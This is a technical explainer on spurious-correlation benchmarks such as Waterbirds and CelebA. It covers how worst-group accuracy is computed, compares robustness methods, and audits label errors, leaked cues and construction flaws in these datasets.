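# How label errors and construction flaws in spurious correlation benchmarks distort conclusions about robustness

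## What is a spurious correlation benchmark, and how is its score computed?

A spurious correlation benchmark is a labelled dataset that tests whether a classifier relies on a cue that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. The usual example is the background behind a bird. Researchers use a handful of these datasets to compare training methods meant to make models more robust. The main score is a model's accuracy on the part of the test set where it performs worst, and that part is often small. Several of the standard datasets also contain wrong labels and other faults, so a published gain in robustness may be partly due to these faults.

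In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset of images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. An albatross pasted in front of a bamboo forest is still a waterbird, but a model trained on waterbirds shown almost always against water may well answer "landbird", because the background was a good guide to the label in its training data. Much of the field's vocabulary follows this set-up.

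The link between background and bird type is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but does not define the label. The background, recorded for each image as land or water, is the *spurious attribute*. A *group* is all the examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *minority groups*, which are rare in training because they break the usual correlation.

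Average accuracy hides the problem. In the Waterbirds training data 95% of the birds stand in front of the matching background, and a model that looks only at the background can reach 95% accuracy on data of that kind, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, point out. The same model would get every image in the two minority groups wrong. The standard score is therefore *worst-group accuracy*:

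$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group $g$, and the indicator equals 1 when the model's answer $f(x_i)$ matches the recorded label $y_i$. The score is the lowest accuracy in any group. The background-only model has an average accuracy of 95% but scores 0% on this measure. The formula uses each example's recorded label and recorded group, even if either is wrong.

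People concerned with AI safety use these benchmarks as small models of a system that learned the wrong cue. They worry that, for more capable systems, the intended goal and some easier proxy will coincide throughout training, so that good behaviour in training cannot show which one the system learned. In Waterbirds the proxy is known in advance and labelled, so researchers can measure how a model performs when the proxy points to the wrong answer. The failure also occurs with real data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray scans. One limit of the analogy is that Waterbirds includes some counterexamples in training, while a real training set might include none. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed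 the counterexamples, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 73.8% to 38.4%.

### The four standard datasets

Waterbirds combines bird photographs from the CUB species-recognition dataset with scenes from the Places dataset. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and Pacific loons, as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird. They pasted the birds onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

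CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, because about 94% of the blond people in the training data are women. The group that matters most is blond men.

CivilComments holds about 450,000 online comments, which crowdworkers marked for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions). A model must pick out the toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of an identity. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection that includes the dataset, defines one toxic and one non-toxic group for each identity, which makes sixteen overlapping groups.

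In MultiNLI, a model decides whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training split, 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains one of those words are labeled as contradictions.

Researchers still use the two text datasets with current language models. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses both to examine what a worst-group gain from prompt optimisation measures, but it groups MultiNLI by genre of text rather than by negation. Readers therefore need to know how researchers defined the groups to interpret a worst-group score.

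The table's group sizes for all four datasets come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), with one correction. That paper merges the CivilComments identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. It lists 2,225 images for each of the two landbird groups in the Waterbirds test set, but *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists 2,255. The table uses 2,255 because only that figure gives the total of 5,794 test images reported in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024).

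| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
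| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
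| MultiNLI | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| MultiNLI | neither, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| MultiNLI | neither, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |

Mistakes in describing these datasets are not rare. The largest group in the Waterbirds training set is landbirds on land, but Kirichenko and colleagues list the four group sizes in reverse order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest. *Mind the GAP* (2024) also puts 73% of the images in the waterbirds-on-water group. A mistake in a paper's description does not necessarily affect its scores, but it is a reason to check the counts against the data files.

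The smallest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. In MultiNLI the rarest training group is entailment with negation, yet *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) found that an ordinarily trained model got 80.4% of that group right and only 67.9% of the neutral pairs with negation. In CivilComments, the same paper's worst group was *toxic* comments that mention Christians, at 57.4%, although the stated worry is that a model will flag harmless comments because they mention an identity. For every identity, the model did at least as well on non-toxic comments as on toxic ones. The score therefore reflected missed toxicity, which may have more to do with the rarity of toxic comments than with identity words. The paper also found that just balancing the two labels did about as well on this dataset as a method that uses group labels.

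Sagawa and colleagues controlled how the Waterbirds images were made, so they could add more examples of the rare groups to the validation and test sets. Within each class in those sets, half the birds appear on land and half on water. If the test set had kept the training data's 95-to-5 skew, it would contain about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, too few for a stable estimate of accuracy on that group. However, because the test set has a different mix of groups, a plain average over its images doesn't describe performance on data like the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore average the four group accuracies, weighting each by the group's share of the *training* set.

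Liu and colleagues report that ordinary training got 99.3% accuracy on landbirds on land, 96.3% on waterbirds on water, 73.3% on landbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land. These figures average 97.3% when weighted by the training proportions, which is the number in their results table, but 85.9% when weighted by the test proportions. The two minority groups make up half of the test set but carry only 5% of the weight in the published average, so changes in accuracy on those groups barely affect it.

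### Three methods in a results table

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples, where the loss grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1% of the weight in that average. ERM requires no group labels and serves as the baseline.

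GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average with a maximum. It computes the average loss within each training group and minimises the largest of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max\{L_1(\theta), \dots, L_m(\theta)\}$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $m$ for the number of groups and $L_1$ to $L_m$ for the average training loss in each group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the current group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that this does little by itself with a large network. On CelebA both ERM and GroupDRO fitted the training data almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss for GroupDRO to prioritize, and both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. With a much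 stronger penalty on large parameters, GroupDRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example, and researchers normally also use group labels in validation to choose its settings.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the hypothesis that an ERM model has already learned what a bird looks like but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing an ERM model the same birds on plain grey, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. DFR therefore keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one fitted on validation data with equal numbers from each group. It uses all of the smallest group and an equal number drawn at random from each of the others, and averages the layers fitted on ten such draws. For Waterbirds, each draw has 4 × 133 = 532 images. DFR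 doesn't need group labels for the training set, but it uses those in the validation set to fit the last layer as well as to choose settings, so a wrong label there can affect the model's weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues compare the three in the table below, which gives worst-group accuracy and then mean accuracy for each dataset, in per cent. CivilComments is scored on sixteen groups.

| | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR |
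|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels in training | no | yes | no |
| Group labels in validation | no | yes | yes, also to fit the last layer |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

GroupDRO's large gain over ERM on Waterbirds ranges from about 15 to 28 points, depending on the ERM baseline. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, ERM scores 63.7% after tuning in Sagawa et al., 72.6% in Liu et al., 74.9% here and 76.8% in Chakraborty et al. The GroupDRO score is 91.4% in all four.

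A method that trains without group labels may still depend on them for choosing its settings. JTT, proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses no group labels in training. It trains once, finds the training examples the first model got wrong, and trains again with extra weight on them. But when Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, its worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Change is Hard*. Across 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, choosing models by their accuracy on the worst *class* worked surprisingly well without any group information.

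The balanced validation set of Waterbirds can also inflate a method's score. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on validation data balanced by class only. This matched their own version of DFR on Waterbirds (92.6% against 92.4%) but scored well below it on CelebA (73.7% against 87.0%). Each class in the Waterbirds validation set already has equal numbers of images on land and water, so training on it provides much of the group balancing automatically.

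### Four kinds of fault

The faults in these datasets do not all work in the same way, and four terms keep them apart.

- A *label error* is an example whose recorded class is wrong. In Waterbirds, according to *MaskTune* (2022), some landbirds carry the waterbird label because their species have similar names.
- An *attribute error* is an example whose recorded spurious attribute is wrong, so that it sits in the wrong group. A blond woman recorded as male would join the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set.
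- A *leaked cue* is information that lets a model score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. A model can often spot a contradiction in MultiNLI from the word "never" in the second sentence, without reading the first.
- A *construction flaw* comes from how people assembled, split or scored a dataset, and not from a single wrong label. CivilComments circulates under one name with two scoring schemes, and GroupDRO gets 69.9% with sixteen groups in one paper and 80.4% with four in another.

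A label error usually also puts the example in the wrong group, since the class is half of what defines a group. If a landbird on a forest background is labelled a waterbird, it moves from the easiest group in the dataset to one of the hardest, where a model that recognises the bird correctly is marked wrong. LaBonte and colleagues knew that Waterbirds contains wrong labels but still reported results on the uncorrected version, so that their numbers would be comparable with earlier ones. That choice is sensible for any one paper, but it helps explain why researchers keep using data with known errors.

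Attribute errors can come from a labeling rule as well as from a single annotation. Liu and colleagues give "Neither Vrenna nor myself have ever fought him" as a MultiNLI example with negation. The sentence does have negation, but it contains none of the four words on the list, so a program that looks for those whole words would label it "no negation".

Group scores can reveal that a model relies on a leaked cue if the benchmark records that cue. The six-group version of MultiNLI records negation words, so a model that relies on them makes more errors in the groups where those words point to the wrong label. Group scores don't reveal reliance on an unrecorded cue, which can appear in every group, and correcting every wrong label in the dataset wouldn't reveal it either.

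## What is wrong with Waterbirds?

No Waterbirds image existed as a photograph before Sagawa and colleagues put it together. An appendix to their paper gives the procedure:

1. Take a photograph from CUB, which has 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. Each comes with a species name and a mask that marks the pixels belonging to the bird.
2. Sort the species into two classes with a list of names. Albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns are waterbirds, and so are gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon. Every other species is a landbird.
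3. Cut the bird out along its mask.
4. Paste it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. The scene's category decides whether the background counts as land or water.
5. Keep CUB's official division into training and test photographs, and hold back a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. Only the training images get the 95-to-5 skew in backgrounds.

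Waterbirds takes each image's class label from a species name and its background label from a scene category. Neither label depends on how the finished image looks, so a mistake in the species list, or a lake photograph that shows mostly trees, enters the dataset uncorrected.

### Landbirds on the waterbird list

The largest known fault comes from sorting the species by name. *MaskTune* corrected the mislabelled landbirds it found, but the passage describing the correction doesn't name the species or give the number of images. The project's code page adds only that the original has "some label and image noise", and links to the corrected copy.

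A newer dataset suggests which species were mislabeled in Waterbirds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, made their own land-or-water labels for CUB and listed the label of every species. Three are plainly wrong. The eastern towhee (a large sparrow of thickets), the western meadowlark (a grassland bird) and the western wood pewee (a woodland flycatcher) are all labeled "water". All three names contain the letters "tern", in "eastern" or "western", so a program that searched the names for "tern" would mistake these birds for terns. It would also match the western gull and the western grebe, but those are waterbirds.

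An error in that list does not prove that Waterbirds has the same error, but the group sizes in Waterbirds are strong evidence that it does. A person reading the list of names would match it to 43 of CUB's species. CUB's official training half has 30 photographs of nearly every species and never more, so 43 species can supply at most 43 × 30 = 1,290 waterbirds. The Waterbirds training and validation sets together contain 1,113 + 266 = 1,379 waterbirds, which would take at least 46 species (up to 1,380 photographs). That is three more species than the list should cover, and exactly three landbird names in CUB contain "tern". At least one public copy of the dataset lists each image's species next to its class, so anyone can check this directly.

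CUB has about 60 photographs of a typical species, half of them in the test set, so mislabeling three species produces roughly 180 wrong labels, about 90 of them among the 1,284 test waterbirds. If backgrounds were assigned at random within the class, about 45 of the 642 "waterbirds on land" in the test set are actually towhees, meadowlarks and pewees. That is 7% of a minority group, so a model that classified every bird correctly would score about 93% on it.

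A model can score above that 93%, because the training set contains the same error. About 72 training images of the three species are labeled as waterbirds, so a model can learn to classify a meadowlark as a waterbird, which the test set counts as correct. The eastern towhee is one of the three, but the green-tailed towhee, also in CUB, is correctly labeled as a landbird. A model that has learned the general look of a towhee can't fit both labels. The background fits them much better, because about 95% of the eastern towhees in training appear on water and about 95% of the green-tailed ones on land. The wrong labels therefore further encourage reliance on the background, which the benchmark is supposed to detect. The size of this effect has not been measured.

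Some other labels look odd but follow the definition. CUB's five kingfishers and two waterthrushes are landbirds in Waterbirds, although most of them live beside water, because Sagawa and colleagues defined waterbirds as seabirds and waterfowl, regardless of habitat. The choice matters more in Wang and colleagues' dataset, WATERBIRD-EDIT, which includes a question about whether the bird lives mainly in aquatic or terrestrial environments. "Land" is a doubtful answer for a belted kingfisher.

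WATERBIRD-EDIT also shows how reusing a wrong label can increase its influence. The dataset tests methods for correcting individual answers from models that read both images and text. Wang and colleagues built it from CUB photographs for which two such models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, gave a habitat that didn't match the label. This makes it a *failure-screened benchmark*, a test set made up of examples that chosen models get wrong. But the eastern towhee, a landbird, is labeled "water", so a model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. The photograph then enters the dataset, and a successful "correction" makes the model call a towhee a waterbird.

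The finished set has 1,136 examples. Photographs of the three species would make up about 16% of it if they had all passed the filter, compared with 1.5% of CUB, but their actual share is unknown. Among the 500 photographs used for test edits, 190 have a water label but no visible water, and only 18 have both. Either mislabelled landbirds or models that miss real waterbirds when no water is visible would produce this pattern.

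### Species errors inherited from CUB

Bird experts who checked CUB also estimated that at least 4% of its photographs, or at least 470, are labeled with the wrong species. CUB++, a corrected version, dropped 119 images, about 1% of the total.

Most of these errors probably do no harm in Waterbirds, where a species error changes the label only if it confuses a landbird with a waterbird. Mistaking a song sparrow for a Lincoln's sparrow doesn't change the label, because both are landbirds. Neither does confusing two species of gull or two species of tern, which are all waterbirds.

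About a fifth of CUB's photographs show waterbirds. If people confused species regardless of appearance, about a third of the errors would label a waterbird as a landbird or the reverse. At a 4% error rate, that gives a rough upper estimate of 160 photographs. People mostly confuse birds that look alike, and few landbirds look like gulls or grebes, so the true number should be far lower. There seems to be no published count.

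The name-matching fault makes this worse for flycatchers. The western wood pewee resembles several other flycatchers in CUB, including the least flycatcher and the Acadian flycatcher. All are landbirds, so if the pewee were listed correctly, a bird mistaken for one would still be labeled a landbird. Because the pewee is on the waterbird list, that bird is labeled a waterbird instead.

### Scenes that already contain birds

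The other fault that *MaskTune* describes is that some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so the finished image shows the pasted bird and at least one more. An image labeled "landbird" may then contain both a landbird and a waterbird. *MaskTune* reports checking the dataset by hand and removing such images.

Some background photographs in Waterbirds already contain birds, so an image can show both a landbird and a waterbird even when its class and background labels are both correct. The damage is probably uneven. Birds in photographs of oceans and lakes are likely to be waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks. They agree with the label if the pasted bird is an albatross but contradict it if the pasted bird is a sparrow, and a model that predicts "waterbird" for the sparrow image is marked wrong even though the image contains one. If this is right, the flaw mainly affects the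 minority group of landbirds on water.

In training, the birds already in the background would act as an extra cue. A scene with gulls in it is even better evidence for "waterbird" than open water alone, and a heat map of the regions the model relies on could highlight a background bird instead of the pasted one. No one seems to have published how many images have this problem.

### Water backgrounds full of trees

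Attribute errors arise because the background label comes from the Places category, which describes the whole photograph. A photograph of a lake may show mainly the forest on its shore, and the pasted bird can hide some of the visible water.

Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, came across such images while testing a method called GramClust, which guesses the groups instead of using the recorded ones. It first trains a network briefly, so that the network picks up the easy cues. For each image it then computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of the network's features occurs together:

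$$G_l(x) = \frac{1}{M_l}\,\phi_l(x)^\top \phi_l(x)$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ holds the feature values of layer $l$ for image $x$, with one row per position in the image and one column per feature, and $M_l$ is the number of positions. Because the product sums over positions, it keeps texture and colour information but loses most of the layout. GramClust clusters images with similar matrices, treats each combination of cluster and class as a group, and runs GroupDRO on these guessed groups.

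The guesses matched the recorded groups for 93.4% of the Waterbirds validation images with the best choice of layer, leaving about 80 mismatches. Among these, Roburin and colleagues found "water" backgrounds dominated by heavy vegetation or sand, and "land" backgrounds with a large share of water surface, rain or mist. The clustering also makes mistakes, so the mismatches are not a count of attribute errors, but an auditor could start with them.

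More surprisingly, GramClust reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds, while GroupDRO with the recorded groups reached 83.9%. Roburin and colleagues suggest that the recorded groups are the cause. If some "water" images look like land, a method that uses the labels gives extra weight to the wrong images, and a method that groups images by appearance does better. They present this as an intuition, and it's a reasonable one, because the smallest training group has only 56 images and a few misplaced ones could matter.

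There are good reasons to doubt this explanation, though. Roburin and colleagues' GroupDRO score is well below the 91.4% that several other papers report, and close to the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues got before adjusting for group size, so the guessed groups beat a weak version of GroupDRO. Roburin and colleagues also tested on COCO-on-Places, another dataset of objects pasted onto Places scenes. If vague scenes made the recorded groups worse than guesses, the same should have happened there, but GroupDRO with the recorded groups scored 79.0%, against 72.4% for the guessed groups. On CelebA, the scores were 85.7% and 77.9%. COCO-on-Places uses other scene categories, so the comparison does not rule their explanation out.

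The paper also gives the size of the Waterbirds test set as 2,897 images, exactly half of the real 5,794. This may be a slip in the text, but if the scores do come from half of the test set, they are not directly comparable with those in other papers.

An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues gives some idea of how much poor group labels harm GroupDRO's performance. On CelebA they replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, but ERM reached only 37.8%, so GroupDRO kept most of its gain despite the inexact groups. The missing experiment for Waterbirds would be to have people label the backgrounds by what they see, then train GroupDRO again with those labels.

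### Cues that may leak from the original photographs

The suspicions about leaked cues in Waterbirds are plausible, but they rest on much less evidence than the label errors.

One possible flaw is that the cut-out birds carry cues to the correct class. If a mask is slightly too large, the bird keeps a thin rim of its old surroundings. A duck cut from a pond photo would bring a little water into the bamboo forest, which would help a model classify it correctly as a waterbird. The outline can also be a cue. A swimming bird's mask ends at the waterline, so the pasted bird has no visible legs and a flat underside that few perching birds have. A model that used either cue would do well on waterbirds on land without recognising the bird, and its score would look like robustness.

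Tests that remove the background can't show whether a model relies on the bird or on traces around its edge, because any rim stays on the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues' test on plain grey backgrounds has this limitation. So do both results from Wang and colleagues, who masked the background of ordinary CUB photographs. The accuracy of one editing method, LiveEdit, rose from 83.8% to 92.4%, while that of their own method fell from 93.4% to 89.0%. Trimming a few pixels off every mask, or filling in the bird and leaving only its outline, would separate the two explanations. No one appears to have published either test for Waterbirds.

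The other suspicion is that pretraining may expose networks to birds in the test set. Most Waterbirds results start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web photographs, and CUB's download page carries a warning that some of its images are also in ImageNet. A network may therefore have been trained on a photograph of a test bird in its original surroundings, with a label such as "albatross". Since the competing methods usually start from the same network, this need not favour one over another. It would matter more for the claim behind DFR, that an ERM model has already learned to recognise birds, because some of that knowledge comes from ImageNet and part of it may come from the test birds themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how many test birds overlap or how the overlap affects scores.

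### Which corrected versions exist

No available version fixes everything.

| Version | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *MaskTune* copy of Waterbirds | Corrects landbirds filed as waterbirds; removes images with extra birds | No reported fix for CUB species errors, unclear backgrounds or cut-out edges |
| CUB++ | Cleans the source photographs and drops 119 | It is not a Waterbirds dataset; someone would have to build one from it |
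| WATERBIRD-EDIT | Uses whole photographs, so there are no cut-outs; labels backgrounds by visible water | The towhee, the meadowlark and the pewee are still "water" |

Researchers who edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also worked on a regenerated Waterbirds.

The method used to label backgrounds in WATERBIRD-EDIT could also help correct the labels in Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each CUB photograph showed any body of water behind the bird, such as a river, pond or ocean, and recorded yes or no. Asking the same question about the Waterbirds images would identify "lake" scenes with no lake in view. However, it would also label a forest with a small stream as a water background, and someone would need to check the model's answers by hand.

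Regenerating Waterbirds produces a different dataset. Sagawa and colleagues published their script with a warning that it does not reproduce their images exactly, because the random seeds differ. Someone who fixes the name matching and reruns the script gets new pairs of birds and scenes, so any change in score reflects both the fix and the new random pairings. Correcting the labels of the existing images avoids this problem.

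Correcting the labels also changes the training set. About 68 of the mislabelled training images show a towhee, meadowlark or pewee on water. With the right label they become landbirds on water, and that minority group grows by more than a third, from 184 images to about 252. Ordinary training then includes many more counterexamples to the background cue. *MaskTune* reported a higher worst-group score for ERM on the corrected data, but the gain could come partly from an easier training set and not only from a fairer test. Isolating the effect of the corrected test labels would require holding the number of training counterexamples fixed.

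Most researchers probably still use the original. The official code page links to it, under the folder name `waterbird_complete95_forest2water2`, and Sagawa and colleagues note there that the WILDS software package downloads the dataset automatically. To find the *MaskTune* copy, researchers have to know to look in the code of another method. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers use each version, but the group sizes in a paper usually show which one it used. A version with images removed can't have 5,794 test images, and one with the three species relabelled can't have 642 waterbirds on each background. By that check, LaBonte and colleagues (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) and *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) all used the original after the corrected copy was available.

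## What is wrong with the face, medical and text benchmarks?

A meadowlark is a landbird, so labeling it a waterbird is wrong. Many labels in the other benchmarks depend more on opinion. Two careful people can disagree about whether the hair in a photograph is blond or whether a comment is toxic. No correction can fix such a label, and a model that predicts the other label hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The datasets in this section contain both wrong labels and debatable ones, and some also have construction flaws.

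### Two people often disagree about blond hair

A professional labelling company marked each of CelebA's 202,599 images as true or false for 40 attributes. The dataset's creators published no instructions for the labellers and no estimate of their accuracy. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) therefore had two people independently label 1,000 randomly chosen images. The two disagreed on 101 images for blond hair and on 23 for "male", which the benchmark uses for gender. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointed noses and oval faces, they agreed on about half of the images, as they would by random guessing.

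Disagreement on 10% of images is large for this label, because only about 15% of CelebA images are labeled blond. If each annotator called about 150 of the 1,000 images blond, they agreed on roughly 100 blond images and disagreed on 101, so about half of the images that either person called blond were in dispute. The annotators saw images cropped to the face, which can cut off much of the hair, so people looking at the full photographs might agree more often.

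CelebA also contains many photographs more than once, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 such pairs with a face-recognition network and checked them by eye. The recorded labels conflicted in 112 pairs for blond hair and in 12 for male. To compare common attributes with rare ones, they divided the number of conflicts by the number that random labelling would produce:

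$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)\,N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{differ}}$ is the number of conflicting pairs, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of pairs, and $p$ is the share of images labeled as having the attribute. Perfectly consistent labels score 0 and random ones score 1. Blond hair scores 0.083 and male scores 0.005, the lowest of all 40 attributes. Despite the low score for blond hair, the labels conflict in 13% of the 859 pairs where at least one copy is labeled blond. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable, since brightening a photograph can make light brown hair look blond.

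By the same formula, the two annotators' disagreement about blond hair is about 0.4, much higher than the 0.083 between duplicates. The duplicates' labels may agree more often because the company's staff followed a common rule or because the same person labelled both copies, and neither would make the labels correct.

Wu and colleagues estimated how many labels were wrong for the 12 attributes on which their annotators agreed well. For each attribute, two people settled on a correct answer for at least 500 images with each recorded value. They judged that 4.2% of the images recorded as male showed women, and that 0.18% of those recorded as not male showed men. They did not estimate an error rate for blond hair because their annotators had disagreed about it too often.

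*MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) checked the blond labels on only 100 images. Three evaluators found that 3 of 50 blond labels and 3 of 50 non-blond labels were wrong. Three errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The paper describes its figures as indicators, not absolute values.

| Check | Sample | Blond hair | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
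| Two annotators against each other (Wu and colleagues) | 1,000 images | 101 disagreements | 23 disagreements |
| Recorded labels of duplicates against each other (Wu and colleagues) | 5,068 pairs | 112 conflicts | 12 conflicts |
| Recorded labels against a consensus of two people (Wu and colleagues) | 500 images recorded as male, 563 as not male | no estimate | 4.2% and 0.18% wrong |
| Recorded labels against three evaluators (Terhörst and colleagues) | 50 images with the attribute, 50 without | 3 and 3 wrong | none wrong |

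The last two rows seem to conflict on gender, but at a 4.2% error rate, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in eight. The duplicates are harder to reconcile with that rate. If gender errors fell at random on 4.2% of the images recorded as male, about 190 of the duplicate pairs would conflict, but only 12 do. Perhaps the errors repeat across copies of the same photograph, in which case comparing duplicates can't reveal them, or perhaps the annotators, who saw only cropped faces, misjudged some people's gender.

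Gender errors matter because 24% of the women in the CelebA training data are labeled blond, compared with 2% of the men. Even a few blond women mislabeled as men could make up a large share of the "blond men", the group that usually determines the worst-group score.

Error rates also depend on the auditors' definitions. Terhörst and colleagues checked 50 images labeled as showing a goatee and found 3 labels wrong (6%), while Wu and colleagues checked 500 and found 57.4% wrong. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues note that facial hair becomes ambiguous when it is short, so the two groups of evaluators may have differed on how much hair counts as a goatee. The 6% error rate for blond hair likewise depends on what three people considered blond.

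A classifier's scores can help separate wrong labels from borderline cases. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CelebA's attributes and plotted its raw scores for each one. For some attributes, the images formed two clusters, with few images near the cut-off between yes and no. For others, which they call spectrum-based, many images lay close to the cut-off. If an image is labelled non-blond but its score is well within the blond range, the label is probably wrong, whereas people may not agree on the right label for an image near the cut-off. But the classifier learned from the recorded labels, so it may also have learned any mistake that the labellers made consistently.

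Wu and colleagues published corrected labels for one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. That doesn't help the hair-colour benchmark.

### Hair colour in CelebA goes with more than gender

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* that only the blond class in CelebA correlates with gender. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training data and 52% of everyone else. Non-blond women are the largest group, at 44% of the training data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, give 44% as the share of blond women and 14% as the share of non-blond women, which appears to swap the two.

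Gender isn't the only cue that goes with hair colour. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, counted other attributes in CelebA's own labels:

| | Blond (29,983 images) | Not blond (172,616 images) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wavy hair | 13,889 (46%) | 50,855 (29%) |
| Bald or wearing a hat | 166 (0.55%) | 14,176 (8.2%) |

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues write that about 0.05% of blond people are bald or wear a hat, but the counts in their table give 0.55%. The difference between the classes is still large. They also noticed that short hair is more common among people who aren't blond, but they judged this by eye because CelebA has no label for hair length. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) also says that most of the blond people are women with long hair, but gives no count.

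A model that stopped using gender could still use hair length, waviness or baldness to guess hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy might rise even if it hadn't learned to use the colour itself. Group scores would show little of this, because the benchmark's four groups are based only on hair colour and gender.

It is uncertain how much these cues add to gender. Bald people are mostly men and people with long hair are mostly women, so the totals above partly reflect the link with gender. The counts in the table don't show whether wavy hair predicts blond hair among women alone or among men alone, which would be more useful to know. For example, all 166 blond people who are bald or wear a hat could be men, which would be about 9% of the blond men in the whole dataset. CelebA labels gender, waviness, hats and baldness for every image, so anyone could count these attributes separately for men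 and women, but hair length would need new labels.

The hair-colour question also can't be answered for some images. A completely bald person has no hair colour, and a hat can hide all of the hair, yet CelebA labels every image as either blond or not blond. A model that recognises a bald head gets images of bald people right without judging any colour. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with mouths hidden behind microphones, so they added a third answer, "information not visible", and gave it to 797 images.

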